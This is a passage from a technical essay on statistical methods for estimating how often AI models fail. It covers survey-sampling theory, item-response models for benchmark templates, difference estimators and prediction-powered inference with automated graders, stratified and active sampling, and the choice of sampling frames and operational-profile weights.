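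The two calculations agree because assuming a single failure rate within each type has the same effect as weighting each sampled conversation of that type equally. Their justifications differ, though. If the graders had read the 2,000 most recent conversations of each type instead of a random sample, the design-based argument would no longer apply, but the model-based argument still would if recent conversations failed about as often as older ones of the same type.

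In this case, comparing the two types is enough to reject the single rate, because 2 failures in 2,000 and 60 in 2,000 are too far apart to be due to chance.

Such a check is impossible for a type that nobody sampled. Suppose the company discovers another 100,000 conversations in which customers uploaded images. The filter couldn't process them, and the graders have read none. Design-based inference gives no estimate for these conversations because their inclusion probability was zero. If none failed, the failure rate for the enlarged log of 1,100,000 would be about 0.22%, and if all failed, it would be about 9.3%. A statistical model can give a single figure, but it depends on which conversations the analyst thinks the uploads resemble.

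| Assumed failure rate for uploads | Predicted failures in uploads | Estimated rate, enlarged log | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as ordinary, 0.1% | 100 | 0.23% | 0.07 points |
| Midway on the log-odds scale, 0.55% | about 550 | 0.27% | 0.08 points |
| Same as sensitive, 3% | 3,000 | 0.50% | 0.08 points |

The first and last estimates differ by more than three standard errors. Each standard error is calculated as if its row's assumption were true, so it leaves out the main source of doubt, which is whether that assumption holds.

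A more elaborate statistical model could include that doubt. The analyst might treat the log-odds of failure for each type of conversation as a draw from a normal distribution and use the two observed types to estimate that distribution's mean and spread. But two types give very little information about the spread, so a standard 95% prediction interval for the third type's failure rate would run from practically 0 to practically 100%. Reading a random sample of uploads would help far more. If their true failure rate were 3%, a sample of 200 would contain at least one failure about 99.8% of the time.

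### Filling in a table of templates and questions

Benchmark scores also depend on the template, the wording and layout around each question. Running every question with 100 templates takes 100 times as many runs as using one template. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposed PromptEval, which runs a small fraction of the question-template combinations and predicts the results for the rest.

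Each row of the table is a template, each column is a question, and each cell records whether the AI model answered correctly. PromptEval uses item-response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, template i has a value θᵢ, question j has a difficulty βⱼ, and

log-odds of a correct answer = θᵢ − βⱼ

For example, a template with a value of 0.5 has an 82% chance of producing a correct answer on a question with difficulty −1 and a 27% chance on one with difficulty 1.5. For a template with a value of 1, the chances are 88% and 38%. If the Rasch model is right, one number per row and one per column are enough to fill in every cell. *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (2025) gives this additive structure as the reason a partly filled table can be enough to recover the whole.

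The estimated score for a template is then

Ŝᵢ = (correct answers observed + sum of predicted probabilities for the empty cells) / number of questions

This has the same form as Royall's estimator. PromptEval chooses cells partly at random. At each step, it picks a template at random from those with the fewest results so far, then a question at random from those with the fewest, so that all templates and questions receive similar numbers of runs.

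Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method on complete tables, so they could compare the estimated distribution of scores across templates with the true one. For the MMLU benchmark, they ran 15 open AI models, including versions of Llama 3 and Mistral, with 100 templates. For two other benchmarks, they used existing results.

With budgets of 200 to 1,600 answers for each subject or task, PromptEval generally did much better than averaging the observed answers for each template. On MMLU, 200 answers are about 0.8% of a subject's table, or two per template, so each template's simple average can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. This makes the templates look far more different than they are. PromptEval could usually estimate the median template's score accurately from 200 answers, but it needed more for the best and worst templates.

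In another experiment, Maia Polo and colleagues varied the instructions given to GPT-4o-mini for grading other AI models' answers. They used about 2% of the possible evaluations. For Cohere Command, one of the four graded models, simple averaging had an average error of 6.6 percentage points in estimating the distribution of scores. The Rasch version reduced the error to 3.1 points, and a version that also used the text of the templates reduced it to 1.3.

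These comparisons are good evidence that the predictions worked on those tables. A new user who fills in 2% of a table won't have the other 98% to check the predictions against. The proof that PromptEval's estimates approach the truth as the table grows assumes that the item-response model is correct. The Rasch version, for example, assumes that no template helps on easy questions and hurts on hard ones. The predictions also cover only the templates in the table. Maia Polo and colleagues leave open how to choose those templates, and users may write prompts that look nothing like them.

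Later work tries to predict results on questions that have no column in the table. Truong and colleagues (2025) combined a Rasch-style model with numerical representations of each question's text, so that a new question's wording can help predict its difficulty. *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions* (2026) cites that work as its closest predecessor, but gives each AI model several abilities instead of one.

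*Beyond Scores* (2026) also uses several abilities and a table of which abilities each question requires. The experiment covered 41 AI models and three sets of mathematics questions, with a random 10% of the questions held out each time. It measured success by AUC, the probability that a question the AI model answers correctly gets a higher prediction than one it answers incorrectly. The method significantly outperformed the alternatives, which scored about 0.50. But one alternative used only the AI model's average accuracy, which gives every new question the same prediction, so its AUC had to be 0.50.

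The AUC is also the wrong measure for judging an estimated failure rate, because it depends only on the order of the predictions. Halving every predicted probability would leave the AUC unchanged but make the estimated rate badly wrong. The held-out questions were also a random part of the same benchmarks, so the test is much easier than the problem of the uploaded images.

### A misspecification too small to notice

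Morris Hansen, who led the move to random sampling in American official statistics, was not keen on statistical models of populations. When Brewer tried to discuss them with him in the 1960s, Hansen said "We don't need models" and changed the subject. Valliant (2022), in *The Evolution of the Use of Models in Survey Sampling*, says that Hansen's biggest fear was that people would stop using probability sampling.

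In 1983 Hansen, William Madow and Benjamin Tepping published a simulation to show the danger of relying on a statistical model. Their population departed slightly from the kind of model Royall favoured, and the model-based estimate had an important bias. Valliant notes that their sampling design was ignorable and that they had results for every sampled unit, so neither biased selection nor missing data explains the failure. Brewer adds that the departure was undetectable by most standards.

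The example of the summaries can show how this happens. Suppose that each summary contains, on average, 0.4 errors that have nothing to do with length, such as a wrong title, plus 0.2 errors per page. The expected total is then 44,000, but the working model still assumes that errors are proportional to pages. Royall gives the resulting bias for N reports and a constant α, here 0.4, as

Nα × (average length of all reports − average length in the sample) / (average length in the sample)

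The reports average 20 pages and the sampled reports average 40, so the bias is 10,000 × 0.4 × (20 − 40)/40, or −2,000 errors. The working model spreads the fixed errors in the long reports over their many pages, so it predicts too few errors for the short reports.

The graders would have trouble noticing this. If the lengths of the sampled reports have a standard deviation of 15 pages, a conventional test at the 5% level would detect the extra 0.4 errors in only about 8% of samples of 100. A larger sample makes the problem worse, because the standard error shrinks while the bias stays the same.

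| Reports checked | Average length | Bias | Standard error | 95% intervals that contain the true total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, mostly long | 40 pages | −2,000 | 1,400 | about 70% |
| 400, mostly long | 40 pages | −2,000 | 680 | about 16% |
| 100, balanced | 20 pages | 0 | 1,990 | about 95% |
| 400, balanced | 20 pages | 0 | 980 | about 95% |

With 400 reports, the test would still miss the extra errors about four times in five. The survey review *Sample survey theory and methods* cites the 1983 paper for the point that a model-based estimator can do poorly in large samples when the statistical model is wrong. In that case the estimator may not be design-consistent, that is, it may not approach the true value as the sample grows.

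### Balanced samples and robust variances

The last two rows of the table show the main reply to Hansen and his colleagues, which is to use a balanced sample. In such a sample, the average length of the sampled reports equals the average length of all reports, so the bias in Royall's formula is zero whatever the value of α. Balancing the average squared length as well protects against a curved relation, and balancing higher powers extends this protection to more complex curves. Brewer calls balancing the obvious counter to the 1983 result.

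Royall had already changed his advice by then. In 1970 he recommended the sample with the smallest variance under the working model, which would usually consist of the largest units. By 1973 he had withdrawn this recommendation, and he and Jay Herson proposed balanced samples instead. A balanced sample gives a larger standard error, 1,990 instead of 1,400 for 100 reports, but it is probably the better choice when nobody knows whether α is zero.

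In an exactly balanced sample, the predicted total also equals the average number of errors per checked summary times 10,000, which is the estimate a design-based statistician would give after a simple random sample. The working model no longer affects the estimate, though it still affects the standard error.

Balancing a sample protects only against bias from the features the tester balanced. If errors also depend on whether a report contains tables, which nobody recorded, a sample that matches the lengths perfectly may still contain far too many tables. Gini and Galvani matched seven averages and still got other characteristics wrong. Royall accepts that random selection helps, because it gives the sample a good chance of being roughly balanced on variables the statistical model leaves out. He disputes only whether the selection probabilities should then determine the standard error.

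If the variance of the errors isn't proportional to length, the ratio b is still unbiased, but the standard error of 1,400 may be wrong. Royall and William Cumberland developed robust variance estimates, which stay valid in large samples even if the assumed pattern of variation is wrong. Their work also settled which of two existing variance estimates for this kind of ratio was better. Design-based theory had left the question open because statisticians compared the estimates' averages over all samples. Royall and Cumberland showed that the more popular estimate was too high in some samples and too low in others, which the averaging had hidden.

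They also tested their methods on real populations for which they had complete data, much as Maia Polo and colleagues later did with benchmark tables. The robust intervals did better than the standard ones, but Royall reports "frightening examples" in which they still performed very poorly, under conditions that were not uncommon and were hard to recognise. A robust variance also doesn't remove bias. For the 400 long reports, the standard error would still be about 680, while the estimate is 2,000 too low.

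Royall concludes that a statistical model can fit the sample well and still produce seriously misleading conclusions, because it can fail in ways the sample doesn't reveal. This is a significant concession, and it resembles Neyman's complaint about purposive selection. Brewer thinks prediction does better when the sample is small or the model is exactly right. If the model is not exactly right, the Horvitz-Thompson estimator is always more efficient beyond some sample size.

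### Calibrated Bayes

Little proposes basing conclusions on a Bayesian model, which combines the data with a prior distribution for the unknown quantities, but judging the model partly by design-based standards. This approach is called calibrated Bayes. The statistician chooses the model and the prior so that a 95% interval expresses reasonable uncertainty given the sample at hand, and so that about 95% of such intervals would contain the true value over repeated draws.

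To justify the same claim, the statistical model has to include the features of the sampling design. If the tester sampled sensitive conversations at a higher rate, the model must include a variable for whether a conversation is sensitive. If the tester drew templates first and then prompts within them, it must include a separate effect for each template.

The analyst can apply this check to the conversation data by giving each type its own rate and using the Jeffreys prior, a conventional choice equivalent to adding half a failure and half a success to each type's results. The 95% interval for the million conversations runs from about 0.16% to 0.46%, which is narrower than the cautious interval of 0.12% to 0.58%.

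Now suppose the true rates are 0.1% and 3%, and we draw the two groups of 2,000 repeatedly. The Bayesian interval contains the true rate for the log in about 96% of draws, compared with about 86% for the usual interval based on the normal approximation. Most of the difference comes from the roughly 13.5% of draws with no ordinary failures, where the usual method treats the ordinary rate as exactly zero. The intervals from the analysis with one common rate almost never contain the true rate for the log. A proper check would repeat the calculation for other plausible rates.

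Little argues that design-based inference is too limited by itself, because its usual intervals need large samples and it cannot deal with missing results or grading errors without a statistical model. Rao, in *Impact of Frequentist and Bayesian Methods on Survey Sampling Practice*, defends the wide use of design-based methods in large official surveys. He discusses calibrated Bayesian methods for large samples, and hierarchical models for small areas, where the statistician has few observations and must borrow information from other areas.

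The repeated-sampling check is most convincing when the tester used a random design, because the calculation then describes a procedure the tester carried out. If staff wrote or collected the prompts, the analyst has to invent a selection process and imagine repeating it. The check also covers only the populations the analyst thinks of trying. If every trial population of reports had errors strictly proportional to length, the interval from 400 long reports would pass.

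## Can a statistical model help without the claim depending on it?

In 1976 the survey statisticians Cassel, Särndal and Wretman described estimators that use predictions without relying on them to be right. In this approach, called model-assisted inference, the statistician predicts the outcome for every unit in the population, then uses a random sample to measure how wrong the predictions are. The random selection makes the estimate valid, and good predictions make it more precise.

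The method suits AI testing because predictions are easy to produce in bulk. An automated grader, usually another AI model with written instructions, can grade a million logged conversations when a company can afford human judgements on only a few thousand. Automated graders make mistakes, though, and the company doesn't know in advance how many.

### Predict, check and correct

Let ŷᵢ be the automated grader's verdict on conversation i, with 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and let yᵢ be the verdict of a trusted human grader. The company runs the automated grader on the whole log and averages the ŷᵢ. It then draws n conversations at random, has people judge them, and calculates the error yᵢ − ŷᵢ for each one. A missed failure counts as +1 and a false flag as −1. If all conversations have equal weight, the difference estimator is

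F̂ = average of ŷᵢ over the log + average of (yᵢ − ŷᵢ) over the sample

The log's true failure rate equals the average prediction plus the average error over the whole log. The company already knows the average prediction, so it only has to estimate the average error. The automated grader made its predictions before the company drew the sample, so each conversation's error is fixed, and a random sample can estimate the average error without bias. If some conversations are more likely to be sampled than others, the company divides each sampled error by its conversation's inclusion probability, as Horvitz and Thompson did with outcomes.

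This argument holds even if the predictions are poor. Royall's estimator also relies on predictions for the untested units but has no such correction, so a slightly wrong working model made its estimate of summary errors 2,000 too low.

Bad predictions do make the estimate less precise. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* shows that the earlier variance formula for simple random sampling still applies, with S² now the variance of the prediction errors instead of the outcomes. If the automated grader flipped a coin for each conversation, the estimate would still be unbiased. But with 4,000 human labels and a failure rate of 0.25%, its standard error would be about 0.79 percentage points, ten times the standard error from the labels alone.

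### Two automated graders

Suppose people read 4,000 conversations drawn at random from a log of a million and find 10 failures. From their labels alone, the estimated failure rate is 0.25%, with a standard error of 0.079 percentage points.

Grader A flags 2,750 conversations in the log, or 0.275%. Among the 4,000 labelled conversations, it flagged 11, 2 of them wrongly, and missed 1 failure. The average error is (1 − 2)/4,000, or −0.025 points, and adding this to 0.275% gives an estimate of 0.25%. Only three of the 4,000 errors differ from zero, which reduces the standard error to 0.043 points. The company would need about 13,300 labels to get this precision from labels alone.

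Grader B flags 0.40% of the log. Among the labelled conversations it made 8 false flags and missed 2 failures, so the correction is −0.15 points and the estimate is again 0.25%. But the 10 errors vary as much as the 10 failures do, so the standard error is still 0.079 points, no smaller than it would be without the grader.

In both cases the estimate equals the one from the labels alone, because flagged conversations happen to be as common in the sample as in the log. Usually the two rates would differ. Suppose the sample had contained four more of the failures that Grader A flags correctly. The labels alone would give 0.35%, but the difference estimator would still give 0.25%, because Grader A makes no error on those four conversations. The predictions improve precision by correcting for chance differences like this between the sample and the log.

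An automated grader needs the correction even if it agrees well with people. Grader B agrees with them on 99.75% of the labelled conversations, yet its flag rate is 60% too high. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports simulations of significance tests on the scores of biased automated graders. For yes-or-no outcomes, a grader with a Cohen's κ of 0.81 (a measure of agreement that allows for chance) could still produce false positives about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. For ratings on a scale, the risk was worst when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers conventionally describe as almost perfect. This is probably because a consistent bias is more likely to show up as a significant difference when there is little random noise around it. The corrected tests stayed close to 5% when the human labels were a random sample.

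### How much weight to give the predictions

Grader B can still be useful if the company gives its flags less weight. Suppose each flag counts as half a failure. The average prediction falls to 0.20%, and the correction becomes (10 − 8)/4,000, or +0.05 points, so the estimate remains 0.25%. Each of the 16 flags, 8 correct and 8 false, now has an error of one half, and the 2 misses still have errors of 1. The squared errors add up to 6 instead of 10, and the standard error falls to 0.061 points.

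*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimator is unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the predictions are biased. In a large log, its variance is smallest when the weight is the slope of a regression of the human verdicts (y) on the automated ones (ŷ), which is their covariance divided by the variance of the automated verdicts. This weight is about 0.82 for Grader A and 0.50 for Grader B.

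The generalised regression estimator, which Särndal and others developed for official surveys, uses a regression slope estimated from the sample. The statistician usually fits a working model that relates outcomes to features known for every unit, which for the log might be a conversation's length and topic. The fitted values serve as predictions, and the statistician corrects them using the average error in the sample. Because the predictions now depend on the sample, the estimator may have a small bias, but this disappears as the sample grows, even if the working model is wrong.

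*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that adding automated verdicts with an adaptive weight is guaranteed to improve on the labels alone only in large samples. Early work on the method had claimed that it always does. Automated verdicts would never make the estimate worse if the company knew the best weight, but it has to estimate the weight from the same scarce labels, and errors in the weight add variance. If both kinds of verdict follow a normal distribution, the automated verdicts help only when their correlation with the labels exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of labels. With 20 labels, that threshold is 0.24. If the automated verdicts carry no information about the labels, the adaptive estimate is always somewhat worse than the labels alone.

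The estimated standard error doesn't reveal this, because treating the estimated weight as fixed makes it smaller than the standard error from labels alone, even when the true error is larger. In an experiment with predictions from AlphaFold, an AI system for protein structures, Mani and colleagues found that intervals based on this standard error contained the true value only 87% of the time with 20 labels, less often than intervals from labels alone. One remedy is to estimate the weight on half of the labels and apply it to the other half, then swap the halves and average the results. This removes the bias but needs a stronger correlation, 0.35 with 20 labels.

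Even 4,000 labels can be a small sample for estimating the weight when failures are rare. Each half contains only four or five correct flags, and these largely determine the weight. Putting the observed rates into the exact formula for the split version gives a standard error of 0.068 points for Grader B, better than the unweighted 0.079, but 0.059 for Grader A, worse than the unweighted 0.043. A company that already has evidence that its grader is accurate may do better to fix the weight at 1 before seeing the labels.

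As a rule of thumb, Arawjo recommends using an automated grader only if its squared correlation with human verdicts is at least 0.4, and considers it not worth using below 0.2. In simulation, a grader at 0.4 helped as much as having about 1.6 times as many human labels. Grader B is almost exactly at 0.4, and Grader A is at about 0.74.

### Prediction-powered inference

In 2023 Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference, which combines a small set of human labels with machine predictions for a much larger set. It quickly became popular in machine learning. In *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, Reagan Mozer points out that its formula for an average is identical to the difference estimator from 1976. PPI++, the later version with an adjustable weight, is the generalised regression estimator. Mozer regrets that machine learning researchers and survey statisticians reached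 the same answer separately, since the statisticians already had methods for allocating labels and checking errors across groups.

The two approaches still differ in what they treat as random. Survey statisticians estimate the failure rate of this particular log. Prediction-powered inference usually treats the log as a sample from a superpopulation and estimates the failure rate of that superpopulation, so its variance has an extra term for the choice of the log. With a million conversations, this term is negligible. For Grader A, it raises the standard error from 0.0433 to 0.0436 points. But the claim now also covers conversations outside the log, and it depends on the assumption that the logged ones are independent draws from the same source.

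A survey statistician usually has a working model with known features and can inspect where it goes wrong, whereas prediction-powered inference can use predictions from any black-box model, normally one trained on other data. If the company trains the grader on the same human labels, it can use a variant called Cross-PPI, which splits the data to avoid the resulting bias. The unlabelled material may also be a convenience sample or a changing stream instead of a complete frame, so it may not represent the same population as the labels.

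Applying the same correction to every group can bias comparisons between them. Suppose half the conversations are in English and half in Spanish, and both have a true failure rate of 0.25%. The automated grader flags 0.35% of the English ones and 0.15% of the Spanish ones. Its average error over the whole log is zero, so a single correction leaves both figures unchanged, and the company reports a difference of 0.20 percentage points that doesn't exist. More human labels wouldn't reduce this bias, as Mozer shows for the similar case of an experiment with two treatment groups. Calculating a separate correction for each group solves the problem. This is standard practice in surveys, but Mozer finds it largely missing from the newer literature.

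The newer work extends the method to medians, other quantiles and regression coefficients, and it provides software that is easier to use.

### Letting the predictions choose the sample

The company can also run the automated grader first and use its results to choose which conversations people read. The simplest way is to make the flagged and unflagged conversations separate strata. Under Neyman's rule, people would read about 250 of the 2,750 conversations that Grader A flags, or about 330 of the 4,000 that Grader B flags, and the rest of the conversations they read would be unflagged. The table gives the standard errors in percentage points, assuming that the observed rates are the true ones.

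| Use of 4,000 human labels | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0.079 | 0.079 |
| Difference estimator | 0.043 | 0.079 |
| Difference estimator, best weight | 0.041 | 0.061 |
| Difference estimator, weight from split labels | 0.059 | 0.068 |
| Sample stratified by flag, Neyman's rule | 0.027 | 0.038 |

Grader B didn't improve the unweighted difference estimator, but using it to stratify the sample halves the standard error. Its false flags then hardly matter, because people read enough flagged conversations to estimate what share are real failures. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from failures it didn't flag, and people would find only one or two of those.

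In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024), Fogliato, Patil and colleagues tested these ideas on CLIP, an AI model that classifies images. They used confidence scores to predict whether each classification was correct, then grouped images with similar predictions into ten strata. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, this reduced the number of labels needed for a given precision by a factor of about 10. On Stanford Cars the factor was about 5, but on Dmlab Frames the number of labels didn't fall, because the confidence scores hardly distinguished correct answers from wrong ones.

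Sampling each stratum in proportion to its size consistently matched or beat simple random sampling. Neyman's rule sometimes did better than simple random sampling and sometimes worse, in line with his warning about bad guesses. On the Pascal VOC images, it gave too few labels to the images on which CLIP was most confident, although those results varied considerably. The difference estimator could also do substantially worse than labels alone when the confidence scores were poorly calibrated, for example when predictions with a score of 80% were not right 80% of the time. Recalibrating the scores on separate labelled data solved this. Combining the difference estimator with stratification added almost nothing, because both used the same predictions.

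A tester can give each prompt its own inclusion probability instead of forming strata, with higher probabilities where the prediction seems doubtful. Machine-learning researchers call this active testing or active inference. The difference estimator then weights each sampled prompt's prediction error by the inverse of that prompt's inclusion probability. The same weighting makes importance sampling possible for very rare outputs.

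Favouring inputs on which a model has low confidence helps people find failures, but it doesn't necessarily make the estimated failure rate more accurate. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation*, Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues (2025) compared seven sampling designs on DistilBERT, a small language model that classified reviews as positive or negative. With 200 labels from one dataset, a design that favoured low-confidence reviews found 85 errors on average, compared with 17 for simple random sampling. Yet simple random sampling was often among the most accurate methods for estimating the model's overall accuracy. A company may therefore need a different sample for finding failures to learn from than for estimating how often they occur.

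Most recent work on active inference uses Poisson sampling, which flips a separate weighted coin for each unit. The number of labels therefore varies between draws, which is inconvenient for a fixed budget and can add variance. If the predictions are too high on average, each extra label tends to lower the estimate, so the estimate depends partly on how many units are selected. In *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference*, Skalnes and Oberst (2026) recommend conditional Poisson sampling, which in effect repeats the draw until it contains exactly the planned number of units, with the coin weights adjusted so that each unit keeps its intended inclusion probability. They prove that, in large samples, the variance is never higher than with ordinary Poisson sampling.

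Skalnes and Oberst compared the designs over 5,000 repetitions with budgets of 100 to 1,000 labels. With a deliberately biased predictor on synthetic data, fixing the sample size reduced the typical error by 30%. They also estimated average incomes in four American states using a predictor trained on California. Its predictions were 8% to 29% too high, but the typical error was still 15% lower than with simple random sampling. The improvement over ordinary Poisson sampling was at most 4%.

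They also tried to make the method fail, using a survey about approval of Joe Biden and Donald Trump. They added 3 to the log-odds of every predicted approval, which raised the average prediction for Trump to 65% when the true figure was 30%. The design sampled people in proportion to how uncertain the predictor seemed. A person with an original prediction of 50% now had one of 95% and rarely entered the sample, while someone at 5% moved to 51% and entered about ten times as often. The labels therefore went mostly to people whose answers were easy to predict. The typical error for Trump was 86% higher than with simple random sampling. The intervals were much wider, but they still contained the true value 87.7% of the time, close to the intended 90%.

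### What breaks the protection

The correction works only if the errors in the labelled conversations represent those in the rest of the log. If people check only the conversations that Grader A flagged, they will find its false flags but none of its misses, so the estimate will settle at about 0.225% however many they read. Labels from customer complaints would have a similar problem.

A random sample can also become unrepresentative after it is drawn. If the company looks at the disagreements and improves the grader's instructions, the grader will fit those 4,000 conversations better than the others, and its error on them will understate its error on the rest. Arawjo compares even informal adjustments like this to p-hacking and advises tuning the grader on separate data. The grader's provider might also update it after it has judged the labelled conversations but before it judges the rest,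 so the company should run one fixed version on all the conversations.

Random selection can't correct the trusted grader's errors either. The estimator corrects the automated verdicts towards the human ones, so it estimates how often people would call an output a failure. If human graders overlook a fifth of the real failures and make no false accusations, an estimate of 0.25% corresponds to a true rate of about 0.31%. If people often disagree about what counts as a failure, even the target of the estimate is unclear.

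Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per AI model or other condition, with an absolute minimum of 15. These numbers are far too low for rare failures, because at a failure rate of 0.25%, a sample of 30 would contain no failures about 93% of the time. Even with the 4,000 labels in the example, Grader A's standard error of 0.043 points is less reliable than it looks, because it comes from just three errors. The usual 95% interval runs from 0.17% to 0.33%. A cautious interval, which combines exact limits for misses and false flags, runs from 0.07% to 0.43%, slightly wider than the exact interval of 0.12% to 0.46% from the 10 human-labelled failures alone.

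Finding no grader errors is even more misleading, because the formula then gives a standard error of zero. If an automated grader misses a failure in one of every 2,000 conversations, a sample of 4,000 labels would show no misses about 14% of the time. Yet at a failure rate of 0.25%, those misses would be a fifth of all failures. Arawjo suggests adding two invented labels, one false flag and one miss, and disclosing them. This is a makeshift solution, but with 4,000 labels it gives a standard error of about 0.035 percentage points, which is better than reporting zero.

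The protection also applies only within the sampling frame. The company found 100,000 conversations with uploaded images outside its original log. The automated grader could read them, but the 4,000 human labels don't measure its errors on them. The grader might miss every failure that is visible only in an image.

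## Is there a defined population of prompts to sample from?

The company in the last example had a sampling frame, the log of a million conversations. Someone who asks how an AI model behaves in general has no such log. Both random selection and a statistical model require the tester to say which prompts the claim is about and how much each one counts. "Every prompt the AI model could receive" may not be an adequate answer.

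### Every possible string

The set of all possible prompts, taken literally, is a defined and finite population. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and it accepts only a limited number at once. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions* (2025) defines a prompt as an ordered list of tokens from a finite vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^1,000, or 10^5,000, possible prompts that are 1,000 tokens long. Including all the shorter ones adds only about 0.001%.

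No computer could store this list, but the tester can sample from it by picking one of the 100,000 tokens at random, 1,000 times in a row. This gives every string of that length the same probability. The size of the frame also barely affects the precision of an estimate.

The estimate would be useless, though, because almost all of the strings are gibberish. Suppose that 100 different tokens could come next at each point in a sensible text, which is probably an overestimate. Then only one string in 10^3,000 is sensible, and the tester will never draw one. If people eventually send a billion billion different prompts of this length and the AI model fails on every one of them, those failures add at most 1 in 10^4,982 to the failure rate over all strings.

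The tester could try to correct this by drawing strings uniformly and weighting each one by how often people send it. Every string has a positive inclusion probability, so the Horvitz-Thompson estimator would be unbiased. But the estimate would be zero in practically every sample. Basu's circus elephant example also shows that this estimator can be unbiased and still give useless estimates.

The list of prompts is well defined, but it is hard to know how to weight them. Software engineers had a similar problem with bugs. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites a 1984 study of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that shows up every five years would prevent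 0.2. Similarly, we learn little from the number of prompts on which an AI model fails unless we know how often people send them.

### Four possible frames

A tester who wants something better than random strings can draw prompts from a log, from a generator or from a list of questions.

| Frame | What the tester can draw | Probability of drawing a prompt | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| All strings | Any sequence of tokens, almost always gibberish | The same for every string | Failure rate on random strings |
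| Usage log | Messages that users sent in some period | The tester chooses it, for example 1 in 400 | Failure rate on that log |
| Prompt generator | Anything the generator can produce, including prompts nobody has sent | The generator's rules determine it | Failure rate under those rules |
| Fixed question list | Questions that someone wrote or collected | 1 if the tester runs them all | Failure rate on that list |

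A generator is a procedure that produces prompts with known probabilities. The airline could write a program that picks one of three types of message, with probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, then a fare class, a length of delay and one of 50 phrasings. It can run the program any number of times, and the share of failures among independent runs is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate under the program's rules. Another AI model can also be a generator. The probability of a prompt is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which the tester can record if the software provides them. Both methods define the population exactly, but it is artificial, so the airline still has to argue that it resembles what customers write.

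For experiments that cover many problems, *Aggregate Disambiguation Systems* (2026) recommends specifying a generator of this kind "rather than treating a benchmark list as a population". It also asks researchers to declare whether a list is itself the finite target of the claim. The advice seems sound, because the same 500 questions can be a complete population or a sample from a larger one, and readers can't tell which from the questions alone.

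A log seems the most natural sampling frame, but testers often use something more convenient. Asgari and colleagues, who compared seven sampling designs, define their frame as the inputs that the AI model receives in operation, but their experiments used three public datasets instead. The same model had an error rate of 7.8% on one dataset and 11.0% on another, so the choice of dataset mattered even for the simple task of telling positive reviews from negative ones.

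### Whose weights?

Each of these frames defines a population, but a critic can still object that no fact determines which one an AI model's failure rate should refer to. This is a version of the reference class problem, which arises because an event can belong to several classes with different frequencies. Suppose a customer on a flexible fare misses a connection and writes to the airline's assistant. The message belongs to three classes, each with its own rate of wrong promises: 5% for all messages in the log, 70% for those about missed connections, and perhaps 20% for those about missed connections on flexible fares.

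Philosophers often treat the reference class problem as an objection to the frequentist view that probabilities are frequencies. Hájek argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that the main rival interpretations, including versions of the subjectivist one, also face it. If he is right, a tester can't avoid the problem by adopting a Bayesian view of probability.

The airline can send a customer's exact message to the assistant 1,000 times and measure its elicitation probability without assigning the message to a wider class. Insurers can't do the same for a client, whose life can't be rerun. But the airline needs the message first, and before release it wants a figure for messages in general. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that making many predictions at once mitigates the problem, although purely statistical tools cannot solve it for an individual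 case. This is mildly encouraging for the airline, which mostly cares about the total number of wrong promises, but it still needs to know how common each kind of message will be.

The choice of weights can change the expected score considerably. Zhao cites an experiment from *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. If 80% of a user's tasks resemble the first test and the rest resemble the second, the expected score is about 84%. If the proportions are reversed, it is about 62%. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues, 2024) describes the target distribution for language models as "usually not well-defined".

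Engineers of conventional software deal with this by writing the weights down. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) describes how people will use a system quantitatively, through an operational profile that lists every operation and its probability. In an example from Musa (1999), 18% of a telephone service's operations are voice calls that someone answers, 17% are voice calls that nobody answers and 15% are fax calls. The tester runs operations in random order with these frequencies. The resulting failure rate has the same form as F, with the profile's probabilities as the weights.

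An AI model needs a more detailed profile than a telephone service. A calculator that ignores spaces gives the same answer to "17+25" and "17 + 25", so its profile can treat them as one operation. But Sclar and colleagues, whom Zhao cites, found that the accuracy of the AI model LLaMA-2-13B varied by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. A profile therefore needs to include both how often users make each request and how often they phrase it in each possible way. The experiment can't supply the phrasing frequencies, because it didn't measure how often people use the formats that lower accuracy. Similarity between two texts is also a poor guide to whether they make the same request, because adding "not" can reverse a request while changing very little of the text.

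Profiles also differ between users. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that the company selling an AI model may care about all its uses, a programmer about coding, and a Python developer about Python. Each can have a correct failure rate for the same model, and these rates will usually differ. Zhao concludes that reliability is a property of an AI model together with its users, and that asking how good a model is in general is the wrong question. I think this is the right answer to the demand for one true set of weights.

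Stating the weights makes clear what a figure means, but it doesn't ensure that they match anyone's actual use. The airline could also choose weights that make its assistant look better. If it assumed that 1% of messages were about missed connections instead of 5%, with baggage questions making up the difference, its failure rate would fall from 5% to 2.2%. Publishing the failure rate for each type of message lets readers apply their own weights.

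If nobody knows the weights exactly, the airline can use a range for each. Suppose it is confident only that refund requests make up 10% to 20% of messages and missed connections 3% to 8%. If the failure rate is 10% for refund requests, 70% for missed connections and zero for baggage, the overall rate lies between 3.1% and 7.6%. This range leaves out sampling error in the failure rates, but it shows the uncertainty about the weights, which a precise figure based on a guess would hide.

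### Messages that nobody has sent yet

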